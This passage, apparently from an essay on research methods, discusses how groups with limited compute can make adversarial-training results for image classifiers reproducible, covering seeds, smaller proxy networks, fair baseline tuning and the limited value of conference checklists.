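The largest network in the 2023 study took more than two weeks to train on four GPUs. Few groups could run it five times for each of two methods, and a full search over its settings would be infeasible. Groups without the computing power for this can still choose the checkpoint on validation images, fix the software versions, keep the log and publish the configuration, data and weights. They can also publish the list of test images that each model classified correctly under attack, which takes almost no effort and lets anyone make the paired comparison.

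A group can tune and run multiple seeds on a smaller network. A WRN-28-10 needs about one-seventh of the computation of a WRN-70-16, so training it five times with each of two methods takes less computation than one and a half large runs. Five runs per method are enough to detect a gain of about half a point. The group could then train the large network once with the new method and once with the baseline to check whether the gain is similar.

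A result on a small network may not hold on a larger one, as happened with CutMix. Tests on the small network can show that a gain is not due to luck or to the tuning of the baseline, but they can't replace a run on the larger one. A difference of less than 0.7 points between two single runs on the larger network does not confirm the gain.

Teymourian and colleagues made a similar compromise. They used three seeds for their main experiments and published the seeds and configurations with the code, but had the resources for only one run on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. There they did not tune their own method, and they gave the older methods the settings from the original papers where these existed for that dataset. This favours the baselines, so a win for the new method is more convincing than it would be under the usual imbalance, which favours the new method. The result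 of a single run could still be due to a lucky or unlucky seed.

### Checklists

Large machine-learning conferences have tried to improve reporting by asking authors to fill in a checklist. In its checklist, NeurIPS asks for a reasonable way to reproduce or verify the results, such as detailed instructions, access to a hosted model or a released checkpoint, but does not require code. These options are not equivalent for adversarial training, because a group can release a checkpoint and still leave out settings that others would need to train a similar model.

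The answers can also rest on promises. Zimmerli and colleagues answered "Yes" to the question about reproducibility because they had run the models in standard setups and would provide the code. That is reasonable for a study that tested existing models without training new ones. But until the code is public, a reviewer can confirm only that the researchers intend to release it.

Authors may complete a checklist without making their results more reproducible, and there is little direct evidence on whether checklists help in adversarial training. The same is true of reproducibility tracks, in which a conference or journal publishes attempts to repeat earlier work. A useful test would have outside groups reproduce samples of papers from before and after a checklist was introduced, then compare how far the results fall short of those reported.

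The known cases give some reason to expect only modest benefits from checklists. DeepMind had published papers, checkpoints, images and training code before the 2023 rebuild attempt and would have passed most checklists, yet the attempt failed. The main weakness of the early TRADES comparisons was that the two sides used different weight decay. A form that asks whether settings were reported would not have caught this, but one that asks whether the baseline had the same settings and the same number of tuning trials might have.

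Reproducibility tracks could also help by publishing investigations into unexplained results, which could give researchers a reason to finish them. The 2023 shortfall was a side result in a study of scaling, and the researchers had little to gain from using thousands more GPU hours to find its cause.
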